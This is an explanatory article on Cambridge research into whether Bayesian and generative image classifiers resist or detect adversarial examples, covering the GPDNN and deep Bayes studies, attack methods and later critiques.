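# Cambridge research on whether Bayesian uncertainty protects classifiers from adversarial examples

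## Why uncertainty was expected to help against adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. With images, the change is often too small for a person to see. Between 2017 and 2019, researchers in and around the Machine Learning Group at the University of Cambridge asked whether image classifiers based on probability theory, which output a measure of uncertainty along with a label, would resist such inputs or at least flag them. Their experiments, mostly on small images of handwritten digits, suggested that these classifiers would. Researchers who later attacked similar models with stronger methods found that much of the protection disappeared.

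### Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

The problem became famous through deep networks, but *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that much simpler models have it too. One example is a linear classifier that separates two digits from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies each pixel's brightness by its own weight w, adds up the results, and uses the sign of the total to choose the label.

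Suppose an attacker may change each pixel by at most epsilon, the perturbation size. The attacker does the most damage by shifting every pixel by the full epsilon, up or down according to the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by epsilon times the sum of |w|. With 784 pixels, an average |w| of 0.1 and an epsilon of 0.1, the score falls by 784 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 7.84. Under the usual logistic formula, a score of 4 means a 98% probability for the correct digit. After the attack, the score is −3.84 and the probability is 2%. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, and if every weight has size 0.1, it typically shifts the score by only about 0.28.

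Results on real models roughly matched the arithmetic. An attack with an epsilon of 0.25 raised the error rate of a logistic regression on 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. The same attack on all ten digits made a deep network misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. For the Cambridge work, the confidence matters as much as the error, because an operator could at least treat low confidence as a warning.

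It is less clear how well the linear account explains deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks bend more along the path towards an adversarial example than along a random path, which contradicts the idea that they are roughly linear there. The account still shows how hundreds of tiny changes can add up to a large one.

Three attacks recur in this literature:

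- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) extends the linear recipe to any model with usable gradients. It computes how the loss changes with each pixel and moves every pixel by epsilon in the harmful direction, once.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind, usually from random starting points, and pulls the image back inside the permitted range after each step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack.
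- The CW attack, from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, searches for the smallest change that works. It minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that pushes a wrong class's score above the right one's.

Carlini and Wagner pointed out that FGSM was "designed to be fast, rather than optimal", so surviving it is weak evidence of robustness.

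A white-box attacker can use the model's internals, including its gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. In an adaptive attack, the attacker targets the particular defence under test, including any detector. For instance, if a defence rejects uncertain inputs, the attacker looks for an image that the model gets wrong with high confidence.

FGSM, PGD and CW all follow gradients, so they can fail against a model whose gradients are misleading, even though adversarial examples still exist. This is called gradient masking, and it makes a model look robust when it isn't. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of those completely and one partially. They also listed warning signs, such as a one-step attack beating a many-step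 attack, or a black-box attack beating a white-box one.

An attacker facing a randomised model, such as the Bayesian networks described below, has to average gradients over many random draws, because the gradient from a single draw is a poor guide to the model's average behaviour. Gradient masking is still a problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) counts it among the most common reasons why a defence looks effective and then breaks.

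### Measuring doubt

Predictive entropy, −Σ p log p summed over the classes, measures how spread out the predicted class probabilities are. For ten classes, it ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to ln 10 (about 2.3), when all ten are equally likely. A prediction that gives one digit 99% and spreads the rest evenly has an entropy of about 0.08.

Log likelihood is the log of the probability that the model gave to the true label, averaged over inputs. A uniform guess over ten classes scores about −2.3, and a model that gives the true label a probability of one in a thousand scores −6.9. A classifier that cannot recognise attacked images should therefore score no worse than −2.3 on them if its probabilities reflect its uncertainty. Unlike log likelihood, entropy can be computed without the true label, so a deployed system can use it to reject inputs.

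A prediction can have high entropy because the input is ambiguous or because a lack of data leaves many different models equally plausible. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, illustrated ambiguity with a digit that could be either a 1 or a 7, where even a well-informed model should split its prediction evenly. When data is lacking, half of the plausible models might put all their probability on 1 and the other half on 7, which averages to the same even split. Smith and Gal separated the two cases with mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. It is zero for the ambiguous digit and ln 2 for the disagreeing models.

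### The hypothesis in two forms

The first form of the hypothesis concerns a model's uncertainty about its own function. Training gives an ordinary network one setting of its weights, and therefore one function from images to scores. Nothing constrains that function far from the training data, but it still produces scores there, and the softmax (the final step, which converts scores into probabilities) can turn them into near certainty. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) sketches a two-class case in which a network assigns a point far outside its training data to one class with probability 1.

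A Bayesian neural network averages its predictions over many plausible settings of its weights. These settings should give similar predictions near the training data, which they all have to fit, and diverge further away. Where they diverge, the averaged prediction is spread across more classes, so its entropy is higher.

A Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, can give the same behaviour more directly. With the common RBF kernel, the further a training point is from an input, the less it influences the prediction there. In *Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness*, Bradshaw, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017) put a Gaussian process on top of a deep network. They called the hybrid a GPDNN and hoped such models would "know when they don't know".

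Goodfellow and colleagues had provided some precedent by attacking a shallow RBF network, which responds strongly only near particular points. It got 55.4% of the FGSM images wrong, but its average confidence on those mistakes was 1.2%, against 60.6% on clean test images. However, it also classified ordinary images poorly, and deep versions were very hard to train. The same paper's result for averaging was less encouraging. An ensemble of twelve separately trained networks, which loosely resembles Bayesian averaging, still had an error rate of 91.1% when the attack targeted the whole ensemble.

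The second form of uncertainty concerns the inputs. A discriminative classifier models only the probability of each label given an image, so it doesn't measure whether the image itself is plausible. A generative classifier models how each class produces images, then uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each label given an image, which is proportional to the probability of the image under that label times the label's prior probability. The model therefore also gives a probability for the image itself. If adversarial images lie outside the region where real images lie, that probability should be low. Li (2018), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, proposed building such classifiers from deep generative models and named them "deep Bayes".

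In an early test, Goodfellow and colleagues found that a generative model called the MP-DBM misclassified 0.88% of clean MNIST digits, but 97.5% under FGSM at an epsilon of 0.25. They concluded that being generative is not enough by itself, but left open whether another kind of generative training might help.

### The assumption both forms share

Both forms assume that adversarial images lie off the manifold of natural images (the thin, curved region of pixel space that real images occupy), where the model extrapolates without constraint. Smith and Gal stated this assumption most clearly. If it holds, a Bayesian model's uncertainty and the probability an input model assigns to an image are both proxies for the image's distance from the manifold.

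This is a strong assumption, because an adversarial image is by construction close to a real one in pixels. It can be "far from the data" only if the region of real images is so thin that a small change moves an image outside it. The model's uncertainty must also rise fast enough over that small change to be detected.

An attack that raises the probability of a wrong class far enough also lowers the predictive entropy, since the probabilities must sum to one. Mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy, so a confident wrong answer makes both measures of uncertainty low, as Smith and Gal noted. Using a Gaussian process classifier, Grosse, Smith and colleagues found in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (2018) that confidence and uncertainty can both look normal when the output is wrong.

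Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, challenged the assumption with an artificial problem called "adversarial spheres". The classifier has to tell which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions a point is on, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million further test points.

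They then searched for errors with a version of PGD that projected each point back onto the sphere after every step, so that every candidate was still a valid data point of the same class. The errors found on the inner sphere were on average only 0.18 from a random starting point, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

These adversarial examples lie on the data manifold. The data are spread evenly over each sphere, so even a perfect model of the inputs would give the adversarial point the same probability as the clean one. A perfect model of each class would label the point correctly, because it lies on its true class's sphere. The example is therefore evidence against using unfamiliarity as a warning signal, but a good enough generative classifier might still be accurate under attack.

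Gilmer and colleagues also proved a bound for any classifier on this problem, which shows that in high dimensions even a small set of errors is close to almost every point. If a classifier is right on a share p of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most on the order of Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With 99% accuracy and 500 dimensions, this is about 0.10.

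Real images need not behave this way. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the images but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had its nearest errors at an average distance of only 1.3, so digit classifiers could become much more robust without becoming more accurate. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a near-perfect robust classifier even for the spheres. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a recent theory text, presents the bound as a warning about geometry that probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself. Still, the spheres show that the off-manifold assumption cannot be taken for granted.

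### The Cambridge group and its first test

The Cambridge group came to the question through Bayesian deep learning, which tries to get usable uncertainty estimates from large networks. Exact Bayesian averaging over millions of weights is intractable. Gal and Ghahramani, both at Cambridge, found an approximation that takes little computation. It uses dropout, a common training technique that switches off random units to reduce overfitting. Dropout is normally turned off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani left it on, passed the same input through the network many times with different units missing, and averaged the outputs. They showed mathematically that training with dropout amounts to approximate Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process, a stack of Gaussian processes. Their paper appeared at the ICML conference in 2016. The method was appealing because anyone with a dropout network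 could get uncertainty estimates without changing the model.

The approximation tends to underestimate uncertainty, which is a serious flaw in a safety signal. Its training objective penalises it for including implausible weights, but not for missing plausible ones. *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (Li and Gal, 2017) proposed a family of objectives with a parameter, alpha, that shifts this balance. Setting alpha to 0 gives the standard method, and higher values encourage the approximation to cover more of the plausible weights. Li and Gal used adversarial images as one test of the quality of the resulting uncertainty estimates.

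Li and Gal tested fully connected networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 units on MNIST. They compared an ordinary network with dropout networks at alpha values of 0, 0.5 and 1, averaging ten random passes for each dropout prediction. They attacked all of them with FGSM at step sizes from 0 to 0.5, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. The dropout networks kept more of their accuracy, especially at an alpha of 1, and their predictive entropy kept rising as the step grew. The ordinary network gave confident wrong labels even at a step of 0.2, when the image still looked like a 7.

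A second attack altered images of the digits 1 to 9 in repeated steps of 0.01 to push their classification towards 0. After 40 steps, the dropout networks' predictions were still fairly uncertain. By the time the networks confidently predicted 0, the images looked like 0s.

This was encouraging, but the test was easy. The FGSM variant lowered the probability of the model's top label, which tends to spread out the prediction, so the attack itself may have caused some of the rise in entropy. It cannot explain all of the rise, because the ordinary network stayed confident under the same kind of attack. A more serious weakness is that neither attack was adaptive, meaning that nobody searched for images that would both fool the network and pass a check on its entropy. Li and Gal acknowledged that some attacks keep images near the data manifold by minimising the perturbation, and they called their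 results initial. Stronger attacks later defeated Bayesian neural networks too.

The two main studies each examined one form of the hypothesis. John Bradshaw, Alexander Matthews and Zoubin Ghahramani wrote the 2017 GPDNN paper. All three worked in Cambridge's Department of Engineering; Bradshaw was also at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, and Ghahramani at Uber AI Labs.

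The deep Bayes study began as a short paper that Yingzhen Li wrote alone at the University of Cambridge, with feedback from Bradshaw. It grew into a full paper by Li, Bradshaw and Yash Sharma for ICML 2019. By the final version, Li had moved to Microsoft Research Cambridge and Sharma was in Tübingen. Only Bradshaw listed an address at the University of Cambridge, and he still had his Max Planck post too.

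## A Gaussian process on top of a deep network, 2017

Bradshaw and colleagues built their hybrid, the GPDNN, to test whether a model's uncertainty about the function it has learned would rise on adversarial examples. The idea is that a Gaussian process typically becomes more uncertain far from its training data.

### Gaussian processes and the RBF kernel

Under a Gaussian process, the values of an unknown function at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. A kernel k(x, x′) sets the covariance between the values at two inputs, and therefore how much an observation at one reveals about the other. The RBF kernel is

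k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

where σ² is the function's variance before any training and ℓ is the length-scale, the distance over which the function changes appreciably. The covariance drops to 61% of σ² at one length-scale, 14% at two, and exp(−4.5), or about 1.1%, at three.

Suppose σ² is 1 and the model has a single training point, where the function is observed without noise to equal 1. The prediction at a new input then has mean k and variance 1 − k². One length-scale away, the mean is 0.61 and the variance is 0.63. Three length-scales away, the mean is 0.011 and the variance is above 0.999, so the prediction has almost returned to the prior, which has mean 0 and variance 1. A linear classifier, by contrast, grows more confident with distance from its decision boundary.

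Two problems had made Gaussian processes hard to use on images. Exact inference takes time proportional to the cube of the number of training points, which in practice limits it to a few thousand points. The RBF kernel also measures similarity between raw images poorly, since moving a digit sideways by a few pixels can put it far from the original in pixel space.

### How the GPDNN works

The GPDNN uses a convolutional network to deal with the similarity problem. For MNIST, Bradshaw and colleagues used a small one with two convolutional layers, followed by fully connected layers that reduce each image to 100 numbers, called its features. An ordinary network would pass these features to a linear layer and a softmax. The GPDNN passes them to ten latent functions, one per digit, each with a Gaussian process prior, so the kernel compares images by their features rather than their pixels.

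Inducing points deal with the cost. These are 100 locations in feature space that stand in for the 55,000 training images, and the model learns both where they should be and a normal distribution over the function values there. Training maximises a lower bound on the log probability of the labels:

log p(Y) ≥ Σ E[log p(y | f(x))] − KL(q(f_Z) ‖ p(f_Z))

The sum runs over the training images and rewards functions that fit the labels. The KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, penalises differences between the learned distribution q and the prior p at the inducing points Z. Small random batches are enough to estimate the sum, so the method scales to large datasets.

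A rule called robustmax turns the ten function values into class probabilities. It gives a probability of 1 − β to the class whose function is highest and splits β equally among the other nine. Because the function values are uncertain, a class's final probability depends mainly on how likely its function is to be highest. Bradshaw and colleagues usually set β to 0.001, so a class whose function is clearly highest gets 99.9%. For an input far from all inducing points, ten functions with the same prior are equally likely to be highest, so each class gets 10%. No class can get less than 0.001/9, so the log likelihood of a single image never falls below −9.1.

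The whole model can be trained end to end because gradients flow from the bound through the Gaussian process into the convolutional layers. However, training from random weights failed for a 40-layer network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, so Bradshaw and colleagues had to train it with a softmax for 225 or 300 epochs before switching to the Gaussian process.

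The hybrid classified ordinary images about as well as the plain network, with 99.3% accuracy on MNIST against 99.0%. A version with a linear kernel had error rates similar to those of the RBF version but worse log likelihoods, which fits the idea that the RBF kernel's return to the prior improves the uncertainty estimates.

### The attacks

Bradshaw and colleagues first ran FGSM on MNIST, with pixel values between −1 and 1. As epsilon grew, the GPDNN's error rate rose much more slowly than the plain network's. They were cautious about this result because FGSM takes a single gradient step to lower the probability of the correct digit, and in an RBF model the steepest direction away from a cluster of training points may not lead towards another digit.

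They therefore tested the GPDNN on the images that FGSM had generated against the plain network. It still had higher accuracy and log likelihood than the small plain network, but it did worse than on images generated against the GPDNN itself, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. On the transferred images, the GPDNN was only about as accurate as a deeper plain network. Its predictive entropy was more impressive, and rose towards the value for a uniform guess at large perturbations.

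On CIFAR-10, the GPDNN again lost accuracy more slowly than a plain network under FGSM, but the attack now worked well against it at much smaller perturbations. Bradshaw and colleagues called both models "very fragile". Even on clean images, the GPDNN with β fixed at 0.001 had a worse log likelihood than the plain network (−1.61 against −1.24), because it made confident mistakes. Letting the model learn β, which settled at around 0.04, improved its log likelihood to −1.09.

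The CW attack uses the scores that enter the softmax. The GPDNN has no such scores, so Bradshaw and colleagues substituted the score differences that a softmax would have needed to produce the same probabilities. They attacked 1,000 images from each dataset and used the learned β on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the attack found no adversarial example for the GPDNN in 381 cases, while it always succeeded against the plain network. When it succeeded against the GPDNN, it had to move the image 0.529 further on average than for the plain network, in Euclidean distance on the −1 to 1 scale. On CIFAR-10, it failed 207 times, and the successful attacks moved the image only 0.071 further, on a 0 to 1 scale.

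Bradshaw and colleagues cautioned that they had used the attack's default settings and that tuning might make it more effective. The substitute scores may also have made the attack fail. When one latent function is far ahead, robustmax holds its probability at about 0.999, and the difference between the substitute scores stays near ln(0.999/0.00011), or 9.1, when the attacker slightly changes the pixels. The gradient is then close to zero and gives the search almost no direction. They did not test whether this caused the failures, so the 381 images may well have had adversarial examples that a better attack would find.

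### Digits from other datasets

The better evidence for the GPDNN's uncertainty came from unattacked images. Bradshaw and colleagues trained models on MNIST and tested them on three other sets of digits. ANOMNIST has 900 digits that one of the researchers drew in a style similar to MNIST's. Semeion has 1,593 handwritten digits that often run right up to the edge of the image. SVHN has photographs of house numbers, which they shrank and converted to greyscale. The table gives accuracy and then log likelihood for a small and a deeper base network.

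| Test set | Small, plain | Small, GPDNN | Deeper, plain | Deeper, GPDNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.0%, −0.039 | 99.3%, −0.038 | 99.6%, −0.021 | 99.4%, −0.040 |
| ANOMNIST | 78.1%, −1.125 | 83.1%, −0.818 | 88.9%, −0.456 | 86.7%, −0.864 |
| Semeion | 24.9%, −9.609 | 32.0%, −2.841 | 45.0%, −4.836 | 31.7%, −3.458 |
| SVHN | 30.4%, −4.687 | 27.6%, −2.151 | 37.1%, −2.837 | 23.2%, −2.599 |

The deeper plain network was the most accurate on all four sets and had the best log likelihood on MNIST and ANOMNIST. On the two hard sets, both GPDNNs had better log likelihoods than both plain networks, though they were often less accurate. The only log likelihood on those two sets that was better than a uniform guess, which scores −2.3, was the small GPDNN's on SVHN.

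The robustmax floor makes the hybrid look slightly better in this comparison, because a softmax has no such floor. Robustmax limits the log likelihood of a confident mistake to about −9.1. On Semeion, the small GPDNN got 68% of the digits wrong, so full confidence in every mistake would have given it a log likelihood of about 0.68 × −9.1 = −6.2. It scored −2.84, so its predictions did express uncertainty. With the same floor, a plain network with 24.9% accuracy that was always fully confident would score about −6.8. The floor alone could therefore account for almost 3 points of the 6.8-point gap between the two small models.

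### Confident mistakes

A model that is uncertain about unfamiliar handwriting will not necessarily be uncertain about an attacked image, and the CW results give little reason to expect it to be. On successful MNIST attacks, the average log likelihood was −0.718 for the plain network and −0.828 for the GPDNN, equivalent to typical probabilities of 49% and 44% for the true digit. Both are close to 50% because the CW attack, at its default settings, stops as soon as it crosses the decision boundary. The plain network was about as unsure as the GPDNN, and neither figure shows how confident an attacker could make the GPDNN by going further. This is an interpretation of figures published by Bradshaw and colleagues, who did not make the point themselves.

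Grosse and colleagues went further, using a Gaussian process classifier without a network underneath. They searched for the smallest change that would make it choose the wrong class with more than 95% confidence, while keeping its uncertainty no higher than on the original input. Each task had two classes: spam filtering, two pairs of MNIST digits and two pairs of clothing items. The search succeeded every time, although the confidence often ended up just short of the target, at about 94.8%.

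Keeping the uncertainty low required only slightly larger perturbations. For the digits 3 and 8, the average perturbation was 0.030, compared with 0.029 when the attack required only high confidence. The images also fooled Bayesian neural networks, whose wrong answers often had high confidence and low uncertainty. These tests were small, with only 750 training examples for each Gaussian process. But the kernel here worked directly on the inputs, so a network's features cannot explain the failure.

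A Gaussian process can still offer some protection, because a long length-scale makes the function smooth, so it cannot change much over a short distance. *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification* (Smith, Grosse and colleagues, 2019) used this to derive a guarantee against an attacker who can change a few pixels by any amount. The attacker's goal is to turn a confident classification into a confident wrong one, which the paper defines as moving the latent function from the 5th percentile of its values on the training data to the 95th.

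Their algorithm divides the input space and computes, for each pixel, an upper limit on how much changing that pixel could raise the function anywhere in the space. Adding the largest limits until they cover the gap gives a minimum number of pixels that an attacker must change. For telling 0s from 1s at full MNIST resolution, the best setting guaranteed a minimum of 76 pixels, with 100% test accuracy. For 3s and 5s shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, the guaranteed minimum was three pixels. On a spam dataset it was less than one input, so the guarantee gave no protection.

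Smith and colleagues left the Gaussian process's variance out of the guarantee because the latent mean is usually near zero in uncertain regions, so they expected little benefit from including it. The protection they proved therefore comes from smoothness. Some evidence suggests that better Bayesian inference also helps. In *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes* (2019), Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues computed the highest and lowest class probabilities that a Gaussian process classifier can give within a region around an input, and found that more accurate estimates of the posterior were associated with greater robustness.

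### Distance in learned features

The GPDNN also has a weakness that a Gaussian process on raw pixels lacks, because its kernel measures distance between features computed by a convolutional network, and that network can be attacked. If a small change to a picture of a 3 moves its features close to those of real 8s, the Gaussian process has plenty of data nearby and does not return to the prior. Bradshaw and colleagues did not discuss this possibility, which follows from the design of their model.

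Attacks on ordinary networks show that features can move this way. A review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), describes an attack by Sabour and colleagues that makes an image's hidden features resemble those of a chosen image from another class, with only small pixel changes. Attacks with other aims tend to have this effect too. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) measured feature distances for adversarial photographs and found that the great majority were closer to real images of the target class than to those of their original class.

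Training the network and the Gaussian process together can make the features worse. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk, 2021), from Bradshaw's former department at Cambridge and Imperial College London, examined this problem. Deep kernel learning models feed a network's output into a Gaussian process kernel and tune the weights to maximise the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training labels averaged over all the functions the prior allows. The log marginal likelihood splits into a term for fit to the data and a penalty for complexity, and researchers had often assumed that the penalty prevents overfitting.

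Ober and colleagues proved that, in regression with a learnable signal variance σ², the data-fit term ends up at −N/2 for N data points. Any remaining difference between kernels comes from the complexity penalty, which a flexible network can shrink by making all inputs look alike. On a toy problem with 200 points, the learned correlations were close to 1 everywhere, and the fit was worse than that of an ordinary network. This badly undermines a warning signal based on distance, because no input is far from the data any more.

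In practice the damage was smaller, mainly because training on small random batches limits overfitting. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 100, adding the Gaussian process improved the log likelihood on test images from −2.30 to −1.13, with the same 79% accuracy. With batches of 500 the log likelihood fell to −1.45, and freezing the network's weights did better, at −1.07. Even this frozen version scored −4.73 on the images it got wrong, equivalent to a probability of about 0.9% for the true class. Ober and colleagues found that averaging over the network's weights as well reduced the overfitting.

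The inventors of deep kernel learning dispute the explanation. In *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out that the best value of σ² depends on the data and the other kernel settings, so the term that Ober and colleagues attributed to complexity still partly measures how well the model fits the data. They add that, if the original argument were right, even a simple RBF kernel would learn huge length-scales, which it doesn't. The objection weakens the theory, but the reply has no new experiments and does not overturn the measured overfitting. Wilson and colleagues also accept that the marginal likelihood can be misleading and that training needs care.

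Later designs tried to make the distances between features reflect the distances between inputs. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) proposed DUE, which constrains the network so that it cannot map different inputs to the same features. A related model, SNGP, limits how much each layer can stretch its input. According to a survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), SNGP recognises unfamiliar data about as well as an ensemble of networks with a fraction of the computation. In a comparison in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026), SNGP's uncertainty followed its true excess error much more closely than plain deep kernel learning's did.

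Neither of those results involved an attacker, but *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) altered images from outside the training classes, which a good model should be unsure about, to make the models confident. SNGP's predictive entropy fell from 1.04 to 0.04, so it showed almost no uncertainty. DUE's fell only from 1.26 to 1.05, though the attack still made it confidently wrong on individual images.

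*Developing Distance-Aware Physics-Constrained Probabilistic Frameworks for Industrial Prognostics* (2025) bears on the question less directly. It applied FGSM to a version of SNGP that predicts the wear of machine bearings. The model's variance barely grew, even at an epsilon of 1.0. Its average predictions also stayed stable, so the model was not confidently wrong, but the variance would not have alerted anyone to the tampering.

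Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, tested classifiers that apply a kernel directly to pixels and have no Bayesian uncertainty. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, kernel logistic regression kept 73.4% accuracy at an epsilon of 40/255 on a 0 to 1 scale, against 28.0% for a convolutional network trained on adversarial examples. The kernel model was less accurate on clean images. The same kernel trained with a different loss kept only 12.5%, so the kernel alone does not explain the result. A black-box attack gave no sign of gradient masking in these models. A kernel machine that learned its own features became less robust with more rounds of learning.

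## Classifying by modelling the images, 2019

The GPDNN's uncertainty was about the function from images to labels. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma tested the other form of the hypothesis, in which a classifier models the images themselves and can reject improbable ones. They compared seven deep Bayes models (four generative and three discriminative) with a dropout network used as an approximate Bayesian neural network.

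### How the deep Bayes classifier works

To apply Bayes' rule, a generative classifier needs p(x | y), the distribution of images x within a class y. Naive Bayes, the classical version, treats the pixels as independent given the class, which is badly wrong for digits because neighbouring pixels form strokes. Deep Bayes instead assumes that a hidden vector z, with 64 numbers for MNIST, lies behind each image. It can capture features such as slant or stroke thickness, although nobody labels them. The joint probability of an image and a label then adds up every value that z could take:

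p(x, y) = ∫ p(x, z, y) dz

This integral is intractable for a deep network, so Li and colleagues trained the models as variational autoencoders. An extra network, the encoder, takes an image and a label and outputs q(z | x, y), a distribution over plausible values of z. Training raises a lower bound on the log joint probability:

log p(x, y) ≥ E[log p(x, z, y) − log q(z | x, y)]

The expectation is over values of z drawn from q.

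To classify a new image, the model tries every label in turn. For each label c, it draws K = 10 values of z from the encoder and computes a score:

score(c) = log (1/K) Σ p(x, z_k, c) / q(z_k | x, c)

This is importance sampling. Dividing by q corrects for the encoder proposing some values of z more often than others, so the score estimates log p(x, c). By Bayes' rule, a softmax over the scores gives the class probabilities. With ten classes, each prediction takes 100 samples of z.

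Suppose the scores for 4 and 9 are −100 and −103 and the other classes are negligible. The model then gives 4 a probability of 95%. If an attack lowers both scores by 50, that probability does not change, but the image becomes e⁵⁰ times less probable under the model. Li and colleagues also built detectors because this drop cannot be seen from the class probabilities alone.

### The model family

The seven models connect x, y and z in different ways. The first letter of each name stands for generative (G) or discriminative (D). The second shows whether the three variables are fully connected (F) or whether z is a bottleneck (B) between image and label. The third is the variable that comes first in the factorisation.

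- GBZ: p(z) p(y | z) p(x | z)
- GBY: p(y) p(z | y) p(x | z)
- GFZ: p(z) p(y | z) p(x | y, z)
- GFY: p(y) p(z | y) p(x | y, z)
- DBX: p(x) p(z | x) p(y | z)
- DFX: p(x) p(z | x) p(y | x, z)
- DFZ: p(z) p(x | z) p(y | x, z)

In GBZ, for instance, the label and the image each depend on z and have no direct link to each other.

In DFX and DBX, p(x) is the same factor in every label's score, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalised, and neither model has to learn it. These two models therefore cannot measure whether an image is plausible. DFZ does model the images, although Li and colleagues classed it as discriminative.

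### Three detectors

- The marginal detector rejects an image if −log p(x) exceeds a threshold, where p(x) is the sum of the joint probabilities over all classes.
- The logit detector does the same with −log p(x, y) for the label that the classifier chose, using a separate threshold for each class.
- The KL detector compares the predicted class probabilities with the average prediction for training images of the chosen class. It rejects the image if the KL divergence between them is too large, so it can catch predictions that are unusually hesitant or unusually confident.

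Li and colleagues used clean training images to set the thresholds for a fixed rate of false alarms. The KL detector needs only class probabilities, so it also works with discriminative models.

### Accuracy under attack

Most of the experiments used MNIST. For natural images, Li and colleagues took the airplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10 and attacked the 1,577 test images that every model had classified correctly. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1 in both datasets. They used PGD and the momentum iterative method (MIM), which accumulates gradients from earlier steps instead of following only the latest one. The table gives robust accuracy under white-box attacks, then accuracy on clean airplanes and frogs.

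| Model | MNIST, 0.3, PGD | MNIST, 0.3, MIM | Airplane or frog, 0.05, PGD | Airplane or frog, 0.05, MIM | Airplane or frog, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBZ | 32.5% | 5.6% | 83.9% | 71.5% | 89.35% |
| GBY | 9.0% | 1.5% | 67.3% | 56.5% | 90.65% |
| GFZ | 7.7% | 9.0% | 67.7% | 58.1% | 91.60% |
| GFY | 5.6% | 6.8% | 67.9% | 59.5% | 91.20% |
| DBX | 6.0% | 19.7% | 4.2% | 6.1% | 96.00% |
| DFX | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 95.65% |
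| DFZ | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 94.85% |
| Dropout network | 0.5% | 0.1% | 19.7% | 18.7% | 97.00% |

Under PGD, GBZ appears far more robust than any other model on MNIST, but MIM removes almost all of that lead. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends counting an image as robust only if it survives every attack. By that standard, robust accuracy on MNIST is at most 5.6% for GBZ and 6.0% for DBX. At an epsilon of 0.2, the generative models do better, with upper limits of 23% to 38%, compared with 18% for DBX and 7% for the dropout network.

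The advantage is much clearer on airplanes and frogs, where all four generative models kept more than half of the images under both attacks.

GBZ and GBY also make the same assumption about the data, that the image and the label are independent given z. p(z) p(y | z) and p(y) p(z | y) are two ways of writing the same joint distribution. The gap between 32.5% and 9.0% on MNIST must therefore come from how the networks represent that distribution, or from how well PGD works against them.

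Some of the robustness comes from the bottleneck rather than from modelling images. In tests by Li and colleagues, DBX's accuracy on MNIST under PGD at 0.2 fell from 36.6% with a 16-dimensional z to 3.0% with a 128-dimensional one. GBZ's accuracy fell much less, from 62.8% to 57.5%.

The detectors did well on MNIST as long as the attack was not designed to evade them. The logit detector caught 91.5% of the successful PGD attacks on GBZ at an epsilon of 0.3. At 0.1 it caught only 52.2%, though fewer attacks succeeded. On images of airplanes and frogs, at an epsilon of 0.05, it caught 17.4% of the successful attacks on GBZ and 9.2% of those on GBY.

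The KL detector's results for the dropout network show why relying on predicted probabilities is risky. On MNIST, the detector caught 88.7% of successful PGD attacks at a perturbation size of 0.3, 20.4% at 0.4 and 0.2% at 0.5. The larger perturbations probably let PGD push the probabilities to the confident values typical of clean images, even though nobody had designed the attack to evade the detector.

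### The cost in ordinary accuracy

GBZ misclassified 10.65% of the clean airplanes and frogs, compared with 3% for the dropout network. The robustness figures do not reflect this higher error rate because the attacks used only images that every model classified correctly.

The pixel-based models performed poorly on the full CIFAR-10 task. GFZ and GFY classified fewer than 50% of the clean images correctly. PixelCNN++, a much deeper generative model that predicts an image pixel by pixel, reached 72.4%, while an ordinary convolutional network easily exceeds 80%.

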